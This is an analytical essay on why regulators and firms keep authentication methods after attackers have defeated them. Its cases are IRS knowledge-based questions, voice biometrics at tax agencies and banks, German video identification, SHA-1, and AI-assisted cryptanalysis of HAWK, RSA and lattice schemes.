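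Publication 1345 is the binding rulebook for companies that file returns electronically. The IRS dates the current revision December 2025. *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Enough for Remote Signing?*, by the signing-software vendor Verdocs, quotes that revision's statement that tax software "will enable the identity verification using knowledge-based authentication questions" for these signatures. The IRS warns that companies that violate the publication may face sanctions, so a preparer who replaced the questions with a better check would risk being sanctioned.

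NIST's ban probably doesn't apply here, because the questions appear in private preparers' commercial software, not in a federal system. So the IRS still makes other people use the questions at least eleven years after thieves defeated them, even though it stopped trusting them on its own website after 2015.

It is less clear how much harm this does. A taxpayer who fails the questions three times has to sign by hand, and may return the form by fax or e-mail. An impostor who does not know the answers can presumably do the same, or skip the questions and fax the form from the start. So the questions add little protection, but removing them would not give impostors a new way in. They may mainly harm honest taxpayers who cannot remember an old loan, and anyone who treats a passed quiz as proof of who signed.

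Some state laws on online notarization, in which a notary witnesses a signature over video, have also written the questions into statute. Florida's 2019 law set a default of at least five questions drawn from public and proprietary records, each with at least five possible answers. The signer had two minutes to answer and had to get 80% right. The Florida Department of State could replace these standards with rules that were at least as protective, without going through the legislature, but the default applied until it did. The notary also had to examine an identity document, so a thief with stolen answers would still have needed a convincing forgery.

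### Reasons to leave a rule alone

Companies invest more readily in a technique if they expect the rule to last. Suppose a new identity check costs $600,000 to build and certify. Spread over six years, that is $100,000 a year, which a small software company might be able to afford. If the rule could change after one year, the company might have to recover the whole sum from its first customers, and might decide not to enter the market. When a rule cites a fixed edition of a standard, companies also know exactly what to build, and they don't have to adopt a new edition that turns out to be worse or impossible to implement.

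These are good reasons to give companies notice, but they do not justify keeping a defeated technique indefinitely. If prescription software needs an audit every two years, DEA could time a new requirement to coincide with the next audit and spare companies much of the extra expense. The original investment is also worth less once the technique no longer stops the people it was meant to stop.

The other defence is that some people have no alternative. This was the argument over Medicare, and DEA made a similar one in its 2020 notice, defending remote identity checks because they let rural doctors obtain a credential without travelling. The argument is much weaker for tax signatures, because taxpayers can always sign by hand and so nobody needs the questions to file. The questions also exclude some people, such as young adults and recent immigrants who have too little credit history to generate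 any. Temoshok and colleagues address the problem more directly by setting rules for "trusted referees", trained staff who can handle exceptions for applicants without the usual evidence.

### Why the questions survived

Publication 1345 requires credit-file questions in the IRS's own words, so their continued use is not due to static references like those that kept the prescription rules from changing. Slow amendment does not explain it either, because the IRS revises the publication every year and could have dropped the questions each time. The latest edition reclassifies software resellers and corrects the names of some forms, but its summary of changes does not mention identity checks.

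Cost better explains why the agencies that GAO examined kept using the questions. No rule required them to, and NIST had told them to stop. They faced something like the market lock-in that David and Arthur described: they had working systems, existing contracts and users accustomed to the process. The IRS and the General Services Administration had switched by 2019, so the price of alternatives was not prohibitive everywhere, although their users may have been easier to serve than Medicare's. The credit bureaus had a motive to defend the questions, but the reasons that officials gave GAO were about cost and access, and there is no good evidence that lobbying kept the questions in use.

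The timing best fits the explanation that agencies had no clear duty to withdraw the questions. From 2017 to 2019, agencies were subject to NIST's restriction but did not have to report their progress, and four of the six kept using the questions. After GAO asked for plans with dates, all four complied, including the one that had refused. NIST also published more help and the alternatives improved, so GAO's pressure was not the only change. The audit covered the agencies' own websites, but the remaining requirement is one the IRS imposes on other people's software.

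The IRS may have decided that the questions were good enough for a signature, given whatever other checks it makes on a return. But it would have trouble noticing if they were not. The IRS ran the Get Transcript website itself, so it could count suspicious attempts in its own records. For Form 8879, the preparer's software runs the check and the preparer stores the result for three years, so evidence that thieves are passing would be scattered among thousands of private firms.

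## Voice and face checks

Banks and public agencies that wanted to stop asking security questions often turned to biometrics, the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour. A voice check doesn't require callers to remember details such as the name of an old lender, and it is quicker, which matters to an agency with long queues. Many of these biometric checks were still new when cheap software for copying voices and faces became available.

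### From a recording to a score

A biometric system first enrols the user. It takes a sample, such as a spoken phrase or a photograph, and reduces it to a list of numbers called a template. The system in ATO's *Voice authentication*, a 2021 page from the Australian Taxation Office, analyses up to 120 characteristics of a voice. When the user returns, the software reduces a new sample $x$ in the same way and scores its resemblance to the template $t$. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

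$$s(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

If a template had only two numbers, (3, 4), a call that yielded (4, 3) would score 0.96 and one that yielded (5, 0) would score 0.60. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would accept the first caller and reject the second. Colds, ageing and bad lines change the numbers from one call to the next, so the threshold has to allow for some variation, and an imitation within that allowance will also pass.

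Agencies have sometimes reassured the public that stored biometric templates are safe, when the danger is that someone can fake the sample presented at the check. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, told callers in the February 2025 version of its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* that voice prints "are unique and cannot be replicated or stolen". It said it stores them in a proprietary format, separately from customers' names. Those measures may well protect the stored voice prints, but an impostor doesn't need them. Any recording that scores above the threshold will do, and the material to make one is available wherever the person has spoken in public. Every HMRC caller says the same phrase, "my voice is my password", so an impostor can also know which words to use.

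A bank can replace a leaked password but not a customer's voice. Temoshok and colleagues mention schemes that let an organisation revoke a stolen biometric template and issue another, though few such products are available. These schemes would not stop a voice clone, because the new template would be made from the same voice.

### Voice checks on the telephone

The ATO was an early adopter, enrolling over 30,000 people in a fortnight in 2014, according to Biometric Update's *More than 30000 Australians registered voiceprints with ATO in biometric authentication rollout*. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits through Centrelink, had 1.2 million voiceprints by March 2020. Its supplier, Nuance, said the software could tell a live voice from a recording, according to iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million*. HMRC introduced voice identification on its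 tax credits and Self Assessment helplines in January 2017. Two years later it had to delete many voiceprints because it had not obtained proper consent, but it kept using the system, according to Biometric Update's *Biggest ever deletion of biometric IDs from a state held database*. The objections were about privacy and did not depend on the check being easy to fool.

In 2017, Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics improving Australian Taxation Office call center service* quoted a claim that biometrics, including voice, could not be "easily replicated or easily stolen". That was probably true of voice at the time, and few people had reason to doubt it. An impostor needed a talented mimic or a recording of the victim saying the right phrase.

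Journalists began to disprove the claim in 2023. In February, Joseph Cox of Vice got through the voice check at Lloyds Bank with a clone of his own voice. He made it with a free online service from five minutes of speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. In March, a Guardian journalist got into his own Centrelink account using his customer reference number, which Centrelink prints on its letters, and a voice clone made from four minutes of audio. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reported that 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million ATO customers had used voiceprints by then. Both agencies used Nuance's software.

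In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* (November 2024), the BBC reporter Vahl described the same test at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. An expert had cloned her voice from a radio interview. The clone passed at both banks, first through studio speakers and later through an iPad at her kitchen table.

None of the organisations that replied to these tests announced that it would withdraw the check. Services Australia's Hank Jongen called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method" and said that the agency applied further tests in unusual circumstances, according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*. In November 2026 the agency was still offering voiceprints, which it calls "secure, accurate and reliable" in *Create your voiceprint*. It also tells callers there that the system can recognise an impersonator or a recording.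 Cyber Daily quoted nearly the same assurance in 2023, just after a cloned voice had passed the check. The agency may have improved its software since then, but it gives callers no test results to support the claim. The ATO was still enrolling callers in January 2026, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026).

HMRC expanded its use of voice checks after the tests. In October 2023 ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, reported that HMRC was considering a small trial (*HMRC considering a voice biometrics trial*, 2023). In March 2025 a minister announced a trial, describing the technology as a system that banks used and promising that callers would pass security "faster and more securely" (BBC's *HMRC to use voice recognition to speed up calls*). The announcement came about four months after Vahl's clone had passed the voice checks at two of those banks. HMRC badly needed shorter calls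 because its phone system had cut off 43,690 customers in eleven months after each had waited 70 minutes. It opened enrolment to callers about Pay As You Earn on 7 July 2025 and had added four more services by 22 November, according to the schedule in HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025).

The journalists' tests show that a cloned voice can pass, but they are a poor guide to how often one would, because reporters whose attempts failed probably wouldn't have published a story. The testers also had the victim's cooperation and the correct account details, and Vahl called from her registered phone, which a thief would have to steal. The laboratory experiment by Hong and colleagues gives rates, but for a system that no bank uses. Despite their different weaknesses, both kinds of evidence indicate that voice comparison no longer reliably keeps out someone with a good recording of the customer.

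Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Its statement deserves some weight because banks investigate their losses. But a call that a clone passed may look in the bank's records like a call from the customer, and the thief need not take any money during it. Vahl had spoken to a woman who trusted a fraudster because he knew about her recent transactions. A bank investigating her loss would probably classify it as a telephone scam, even if the fraudster had learned about the transactions by passing a voice check.

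### NIST's ban

NIST took a different view from the banks. In its July 2025 volume on authentication, it wrote, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST uses "shall not" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It gives no specific reason for the rule but places it in the subsection on presentation attacks, which suggests that it was more worried about imitation than chance matches.

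The volume is about logging in to US government systems, so the ban does not bind banks or foreign tax authorities. HMRC therefore broke no rule when it enrolled its first Pay As You Earn callers in the same month. It is less clear whether the ban covers a US agency's helpline where staff answer the calls.

Some people would lose a useful check if every organisation followed NIST. BISI's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, an analysis of voice cloning, notes that voice checks have helped people with little digital experience or complex accessibility needs. HMRC's fallback is security questions, which are weak for other reasons. These drawbacks don't make a cloned voice any easier to detect, but they are a good reason to find those callers another check, such as a call back to a registered number.

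### Tests for liveness

NIST kept face recognition on the condition that systems try to detect presentation attacks. Vendors usually call this liveness detection. The software looks for signs of a living person, such as natural movement or the way skin reflects light, and for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a mask.

Laboratories test a system's ability to detect fakes using the methods in ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard. Testers make several types of fake, present each type to the system's own camera many times and count how often it succeeds. For a login, the most useful result is the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attempts in which the system both accepts the fake as a live person and matches it to the victim. The standard covers testing and reporting but leaves the pass mark to whoever cites it. NIST recommends a limit of 7%.

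A test needs a fair number of attempts to support such a limit. If the true success rate were 7%, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts would be $0.93^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 42$. A laboratory that stopped after ten attempts with no successes would show very little, because a system with a 7% rate would pass that test almost half the time.

How the laboratory groups its results also matters. Suppose a system stops all of 100 printed photographs and accepts all of ten masks. The fakes' overall success rate is 9%, but a thief with a mask always gets in. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, testers report each type of fake separately so that the overall rate doesn't hide this.

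### Attacks that bypass the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks made in front of the sensor, so a product can stop every mask and photograph in a laboratory test and still accept a fake video injected in place of the camera's. A synthetic video may have none of the signs of a physical fake, such as the edge of a mask or glare from a screen. Some liveness software may detect flaws in the video itself, but passing a test under this standard is no evidence that it does.

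CEN, the European standards committee, published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024 for attacks that feed false data into a system. It distinguishes the route the data takes from its content, such as a replayed recording or a deepfake. Testers try combinations of the two, because a system may block a crude deepfake but accept a better one by the same route. A technical specification (TS) has less standing than a full European standard.

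Few products seem to have gone through such a test so far. In November 2025 iProov (2025), which sells face checks, announced that an accredited laboratory had tested its product against the CEN specification and that it was the first and only vendor to meet NIST's new biometric requirements. Both claims come from the company's own publicity, and an independent comparison of several products would be much more useful to a buyer.

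NIST's 2025 authentication volume has a subsection on injection attacks, but much of what it asks for is optional.

| Provision | Force |
|---|---|
| Detect presentation attacks on face recognition | Shall |
| Detect presentation attacks on fingerprint and iris recognition | Should |
| Keep successful presentation attacks below 7% in testing | Should |
| Check the integrity of the sensor and the device that contains it | Should |
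| Compare samples on the user's own device instead of centrally | Should |
| If comparing centrally, authenticate the sensor or device before capture | Shall |
| If comparing centrally, protect the channel from the sensor to the verifier | Shall |

The stricter duties apply to central comparison because, as Temoshok and colleagues explain, central verifiers expose users to attack on a larger scale. Someone who finds a way to inject video into a bank's central system can try it on many customers, while an attack on the face check in one phone usually opens only what that phone protects. The sensor or device must be authenticated as well as the channel protected, because a secure connection will still deliver a false video from a compromised phone.

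None of these provisions sets a maximum success rate for injection attacks comparable to the 7% limit for presentation attacks. An agency can therefore meet every "shall" requirement in the table without knowing how often an injected video would pass the check. Certification may begin to fill this gap. Biometric Update reported that the criteria the Kantara Initiative published in 2026 for NIST's revised guidelines cover injection attack detection.

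### Video identification in Germany

In Germany, two authorities relied on the same kind of check, and only one withdrew it. The check was video identification, or Video-Ident, in which a customer holds an identity document up to a camera. An employee or a program checks the document's security features and compares its photograph with the customer's face. German residents have used it to open bank accounts, sign up for mobile phones and obtain electronic signatures that are valid throughout the EU. Someone who passes once under a false identity can therefore use that identity with other services that never review the video.

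The financial regulator, BaFin, accepted video identification in a 2014 circular to the firms it supervises. In June 2016 it limited the method to banks and required each customer to make a bank transfer as a further check, according to *Germany*, a summary by the law firm CMS. BaFin replaced those rules in April 2017 with *Circular 3/2017 (GW)* (2017). The new circular has sections on trained staff, secure premises, verification of the document and the person, and a one-time transaction number, but none on a bank transfer. It also opened the method to every firm under BaFin's supervision that has to identify customers under the money-laundering law. BaFin was trying to satisfy both the police and customers who wanted a seamless process, according to its *New regulations for video identification*.

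The Federal Office for Information Security warned about the technique, and in 2020 the federal data protection commissioner declared it inadmissible for health data that needed very strong protection. The government told critics that it knew of no concrete security incident.

On 10 August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, disclosed that its researcher Martin Tschirsich had beaten six video identification services by combining several video sources, using open-source software and simple materials. *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022) reports that the attacks fooled both human operators and algorithms, and that nobody had detected them before the club's disclosure. Tschirsich used the method to open a volunteer's electronic health record, which included prescriptions, diagnoses and treatment documents. In principle, he could have done the same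 to any of the 73 million people with public health insurance. The club judged the attack practical for an interested hobbyist.

The demonstration beat six commercial services without an advanced deepfake, so many fraudsters could probably have carried out the same attack. None of the six services had noticed the attacks, so a lack of known incidents was weak evidence of safety. The demonstration does not give a success rate, and it is not evidence that criminals were already using the method.

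The club had told the supervisory authorities at the start of that week. Within days, gematik, the body responsible for Germany's digital health network, banned video identification on the network. The digital industry association Bitkom objected that gematik had shut out every provider without warning instead of approaching the suspect ones and working out fixes. It said patients who wanted to use digital health services would now have to go in person to their insurer or a post office. Bitkom represents the industry, but the ban did inconvenience patients. The national identity card had offered secure online identification for about ten years, but hardly anyone used it.

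Part of the industry soon returned to health insurance. In December 2022 the identification company Nect announced in *Volle Flexibilität* (2022) that insurers could use its fully automated video check to register people for their online branches. The company offered other methods, based on electronic identity cards and passports, for the health network itself. If Nect's account is right, the authorities had begun to distinguish between services by how much harm an impostor could do.

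BaFin's circular stayed in use. Almost three years after the demonstration, a leaflet from the city of Mainz (Landeshauptstadt Mainz, 2025) still described it as the governing rule and as ensuring security comparable to in-person identification. In April 2024 the finance ministry published a draft ordinance to give video identification a firm legal basis. Until then it had rested only on administrative practice, according to PayTechLaw's *Video identification*. The association of German banks lobbied to keep the "proven" procedure of the 2017 circular, according to its entry in parliament's lobbying register (Bundesverband deutscher Banken, *Vorschläge zur Einführung einer Rechtsverordnung zur Videoidentifizierung (GwVideoIdentV-E)*, 2024), which was still current in June 2026. The entry is direct evidence that users of a defeated technique wanted to keep its endorsement, but it does not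 show that their lobbying decided the outcome.

In July 2025, the Bavarian interior ministry (Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern) told businesses outside the financial sector that they could not use video identification under BaFin's circular until further notice (*Auslegungs- und Anwendungshinweise zum Geldwäschegesetz (GwG) Anlage 1*). The ministry pointed to the finance ministry's power to authorise the method by ordinance. Its refusal therefore seems to follow from the lack of an ordinance rather than from the hackers' findings.

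Health and financial authorities have some good reasons to respond differently. A bank can freeze an account that a thief has opened, but nobody can make a disclosed diagnosis secret again. Gematik could also close the entrance to one network, whereas BaFin would have had to change the procedures of a whole industry. But criminals value accounts in strangers' names because they need somewhere to receive stolen money. The ability to freeze accounts later is therefore a better reason for a slower withdrawal than for no withdrawal.

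The next fixed date is 10 July 2027, when the EU's new money-laundering rules start to apply, according to *Geldwäscheprävention in der anwaltlichen Praxis und Geldwäscheaufsicht ab dem 10.07.2027* (2025), an overview from BRAK, the German federal bar. That is almost five years after the demonstration, whereas gematik responded to it in less than a week.

### What a second check adds

Organisations that keep voice or face checks usually defend them by saying that no customer depends on one check alone. Halifax told Vahl that its "layered approach" gave the right level of protection, and both banks said voice ID was more secure than traditional questions. The layering argument is partly right, but its strength depends on how the organisation combines the checks.

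Suppose a bank requires both the customer's phone and the customer's voice, and one would-be thief in 1,000 manages to get the phone. If the voice check wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, only one thief in 10 million passes both checks, assuming the two are independent. If every thief instead had a voice clone as good as the best ones in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, which passed 82.7% of the time, about one in 1,200 would get in, compared with one in 1,000 if there were no voice check. The customer would still be fairly safe, but almost all of the protection would come from the phone.

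The voice check would work better against poorer clones. At the experiment's lowest acceptance rate, 43.1%, it would stop more than half of the thieves who had the phone. It also stops anyone who does not make a clone. A bank could therefore reasonably keep the check, as long as it did not relax the phone requirement for callers who passed.

HMRC uses voice as a substitute for its questions. An enrolled caller who passes the voice check skips them, and a caller whose voice fails can still answer them. A thief can therefore succeed by either route. If $p_v$ is the chance that a clone passes and $p_q$ the chance that the thief can answer the questions, the chance of getting in by at least one route is

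$$1 - (1 - p_v)(1 - p_q)$$

again assuming independence. With $p_v$ at 43.1% and $p_q$ at 30%, the result is 60%, twice the chance with questions alone. So adding a voice check can make an account less safe even if the check is better than the questions at stopping most impostors. Centrelink's arrangement is similar, since a voiceprint lets callers skip the PIN and the security questions, although they still need a customer number.

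Voice checks may still be safer than security questions against ordinary fraud, as the banks argued. Criminals can buy stolen personal details in bulk but have to find a recording of each victim, which takes more work unless the victim speaks in public. Banks can also ask for more evidence before making a payment than before reading out a balance. Santander told Vahl that its checks depended on what the customer wanted to do. This approach protects money better than information, and a fraudster can use a list of recent transactions to win the customer's trust later.

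Voice comparison may be more useful for spotting known fraudsters than for verifying customers at login. The ATO creates some voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. A criminal who rings about many accounts in the same voice could trigger an alert, but one who uses a different voice clone each time would probably avoid it. If the alert fails, the thief still faces the other checks, which a wrong match at login would let them skip.

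## Cryptographic algorithms

Phones use digital signatures to confirm that a software update came from the manufacturer, and pharmacies use them to confirm that a doctor issued a prescription. A good voice clone can pass because voice checks have to tolerate some variation, but a signature check rejects anything even slightly wrong. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to finish a calculation that, as far as cryptographers know, would take longer than anyone could wait.

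### How a signature works

Each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, software first puts it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. SHA-1, a hash function that most secure websites once relied on, produces digests of 160 binary digits, or bits. Changing a single comma produces a completely different digest. The software then combines the digest with the private key to make the signature.

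RSA, which dates from 1978, is the oldest signature method still in wide use. In a toy version, the signer picks the prime numbers 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, with a public exponent, 3. From the two primes the signer works out a private exponent, 7. If a file's digest is 4, the signature is

$$s = 4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

where mod 33 means the remainder after dividing by 33. The recipient calculates $16^3 \bmod 33$, gets 4, and sees that it matches the file's digest. To sign a different file, a forger needs the private exponent, which is easy to find once 33 has been split into 3 and 11. A typical real key is 617 digits long, and no publicly known method can factor a number of that size on existing computers. Many newer signatures use elliptic curves, which rest on a different problem and need keys of only about 256 bits.

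The signature covers only the digest, so if two files have the same digest, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. A fraudster with a collision could ask a company to sign a harmless contract and then attach the signature to a ruinous one. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than digests, so a hash function is safe only if collisions are too hard to find. Among $k$ files there are about $k^2/2$ pairs, and each pair has a $2^{-160}$ chance of sharing a SHA-1 digest. Someone who tries files at random therefore needs about $2^{80}$ of them, a 25-digit number.

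### Why nobody can be sure

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that forging an RSA signature requires factoring the key. Mathematicians may have missed a fast factoring method. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), writes that RSA is "(probably)" based on the difficulty of factoring. Hash functions like SHA-1 have even less theory behind them. Their designers make them scramble a file's bits many times, and other people look for patterns in the output.

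A proof that forging signatures is hard for every possible method is unlikely to arrive soon, because it would also settle P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation that has been open since 1971.

Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many capable people have failed to break it. Bellovin notes that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. But the strength of this evidence depends on how capable the attackers were, and AI models now try ideas that nobody had tried before. A long record of failed attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

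### SHA-1, from 1995 to 2030

NIST made SHA-1 a federal standard in April 1995. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a way to find collisions in about $2^{69}$ steps, about 2,000 times fewer than a random search needs but still too many for anyone to carry out at the time. The next year, NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical. It deprecated the function in 2011 and forbade agencies to make new signatures with it after 2013. In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 from all uses by 31 December 2030.

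| Date | Event | Time until the ban on new signatures (end of 2013) | Time until final retirement (end of 2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | First theoretical attack | 8 years 10 months | 25 years 10 months |
| March 2006 | NIST tells agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 | 7 years 9 months | 24 years 9 months |
| January 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 | 2 years 11 months | 19 years 11 months |
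| February 2017 | First public collision | Ban already 3 years old | 13 years 10 months |
| December 2022 | NIST announces the final date | Ban already almost 9 years old | 8 years |

The 2017 collision took more than nine quintillion SHA-1 calculations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one processor plus 110 years on one graphics chip. The researchers estimated that an attacker could rent the computing power for the costlier phase for about $110,000. Such a price had been foreseeable since 2012, when the security writer Bruce Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel that a collision would cost $173,000 by 2018.

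In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more useful attack, in which the forger can choose how each of the two files begins. They estimated its cost at about $45,000 and used it to transfer a signature from one person's encryption key to a key in someone else's name.

Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when anyone finds an attack that beats random search, even if nobody can afford to run it. In that sense SHA-1 was broken in 2005. It was defeated later, on a date that depends on how much the adversary would pay. An intelligence agency might have paid the 2012 price to forge a software update, while few fraudsters would pay even $45,000 to forge a signature on an ordinary contract.

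NIST acted in time for signatures, since its ban came three years before the public collision. The companies that issue website certificates did not stop signing them with SHA-1 until 2016, and Google's Chrome browser began to reject the remaining ones only a month before the collision appeared. A replacement, the SHA-2 family, had been a NIST standard since 2002, and most of the delay was the time it took to change installed software.

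The danger was smaller than the gap of almost 26 years suggests. A forger who uses a collision has to prepare both files and get the victim to sign one of them, so banning new SHA-1 signatures removes most of the risk. Nobody has found a practical way to match the digest of a file that someone else has already written. SHA-1 also has uses where collisions do no harm, and these explain much of the delay until 2030.

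A rule that cites a fixed edition of a standard could keep SHA-1 in use after NIST withdraws it. NIST plans to remove SHA-1 from the federal standard for hash functions, but DEA's rule on electronic prescriptions cites the 2008 edition, which includes it. That reference will not change unless DEA amends the rule.

### AI against old and new algorithms

People found the weaknesses in SHA-1 through 12 years of public research. In 2026, AI models began to do similar work in days or weeks.

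Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that one of the AI company's models had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a post-quantum standard, meaning one designed to resist quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built a large enough one. The model worked for about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and cut the expected work of recovering a key in the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps, a factor of 67 million. Estimates for the two larger versions fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$. Nobody could carry out either of those attacks, but NIST's lowest security category requires roughly $2^{143}$ steps, so the middle version would no longer qualify.

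Qtonic Quantum reported in a newsletter that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, but that Anthropic had told them in June, so they had several weeks to check the mathematics. Even so, the time from warning to withdrawal was at most two months, compared with almost nine years for SHA-1 signatures. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, but it was not yet a standard and no installed products depended on it.

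AI also made attacks on old RSA keys easier. In September, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. The software then factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number published as a challenge, in ten days, using the equivalent of about 30 years of computing on a single chip (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Claude contributed engineering rather than a new mathematical idea.

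In November, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found easier ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold reduction in computation and says that forging one signature takes four billion queries, presumably requests to the device that holds the key. A device that answered 1,000 requests a second would take 46 days to answer them all, which would give its owner plenty of time to notice the attack.

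NIST had barred federal agencies from making new signatures with 1024-bit RSA after 2013, the same deadline as for SHA-1. The DeepMind findings therefore mainly affect old equipment whose owners never switched.

### An attack on the designated successor

Governments want to replace RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms, most of which use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the security of these algorithms depends, roughly, on how hard it is to find the grid point nearest to a given position. NIST's main post-quantum standards, published in 2024, are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, which are more efficient than unstructured ones but have extra regularity that may help an attacker.

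On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published lattice results that an unreleased model had found. Two weeks earlier it had shown them to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts. The most prominent result was an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential.

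CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not broken. The new algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack those standards than the best known attacks, which are already far from feasible. Bellovin commented that an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also finds that lattice-based cryptography is not broken.

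A better algorithm can be a worse attack. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes $2^{n/4}$ steps on a problem of size $n$, and the new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$.

| Size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{1000}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{1024}$ | $2^{1728}$ |
| 16,384 | $2^{4096}$ | $2^{2744}$ |

The old attack is much faster at small sizes, and the new one is faster only at very large sizes. Larger keys also add less security than before. Going from the top row to the bottom one adds 3,840 to the old attack's exponent but only 1,744 to the new one's. CIRG likewise describes the significance of Anthropic's result as asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how the work required grows with size. It expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break.

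Some cryptographers had doubted the security of structured lattices before any AI attacked them. The cr.yp.to blog (June 2026) criticised a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, a structured lattice problem. The paper proved that ring-LWE is hard if certain problems on "ideal lattices" are hard. The blog argued that no expert would still rely on that assumption. Such a proof can be correct and still give little protection, because it moves the uncertainty from one problem to another.

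The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes four papers from Anthropic's results, one containing the attack and three supporting the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers do not have to trust the model that wrote them. They still have to read the theorems carefully, because Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions hold. CIRG regards the findings as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. It also gives weight to Anthropic's report of finding no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, but people have trusted RSA for decades on the same kind of evidence.

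CIRG advised organisations to keep replacing RSA and elliptic curves, since a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two algorithms with different mathematical foundations so an attacker must break both. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Nobody has broken NIST's successor to RSA and elliptic curves, but it looks a little less safe than it did, and CIRG wants NIST to standardise more alternatives based on other designs.

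### Discoveries that officials would not describe

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement. They said, according to Matishak and Martin, that AI companies had told the government about new findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

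Many people assumed that the agencies meant the lattice results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) corrected this the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery concerned other algorithms, which are now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

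On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies have moved the migration of their own systems up to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

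Neither the governments nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, and Whitehouse declined to say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. Outsiders have tried to infer both from the NSA's technical guidance, which tells operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists and gives examples. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the examples cover the popular 256-bit elliptic curves, while the larger curve P-384 and RSA remain acceptable as a stopgap, and concluded that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". On this reading, the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a quantum computer to run it. Bellovin read the guidance similarly and inferred that AI had made no progress on factoring.

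Alternatively, the guidance might simply restate existing policy. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the listed algorithms, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. However, the NSA's treatment of RSA gives some support to Valsorda's interpretation, though it falls well short of confirming it. The NSA allows 2048-bit RSA in some older systems. By NIST's published ratings, breaking it takes about $2^{112}$ steps, compared with $2^{128}$ for a 256-bit curve. An agency that still believed those ratings would have little reason to tolerate the weaker algorithm while singling out the stronger one.

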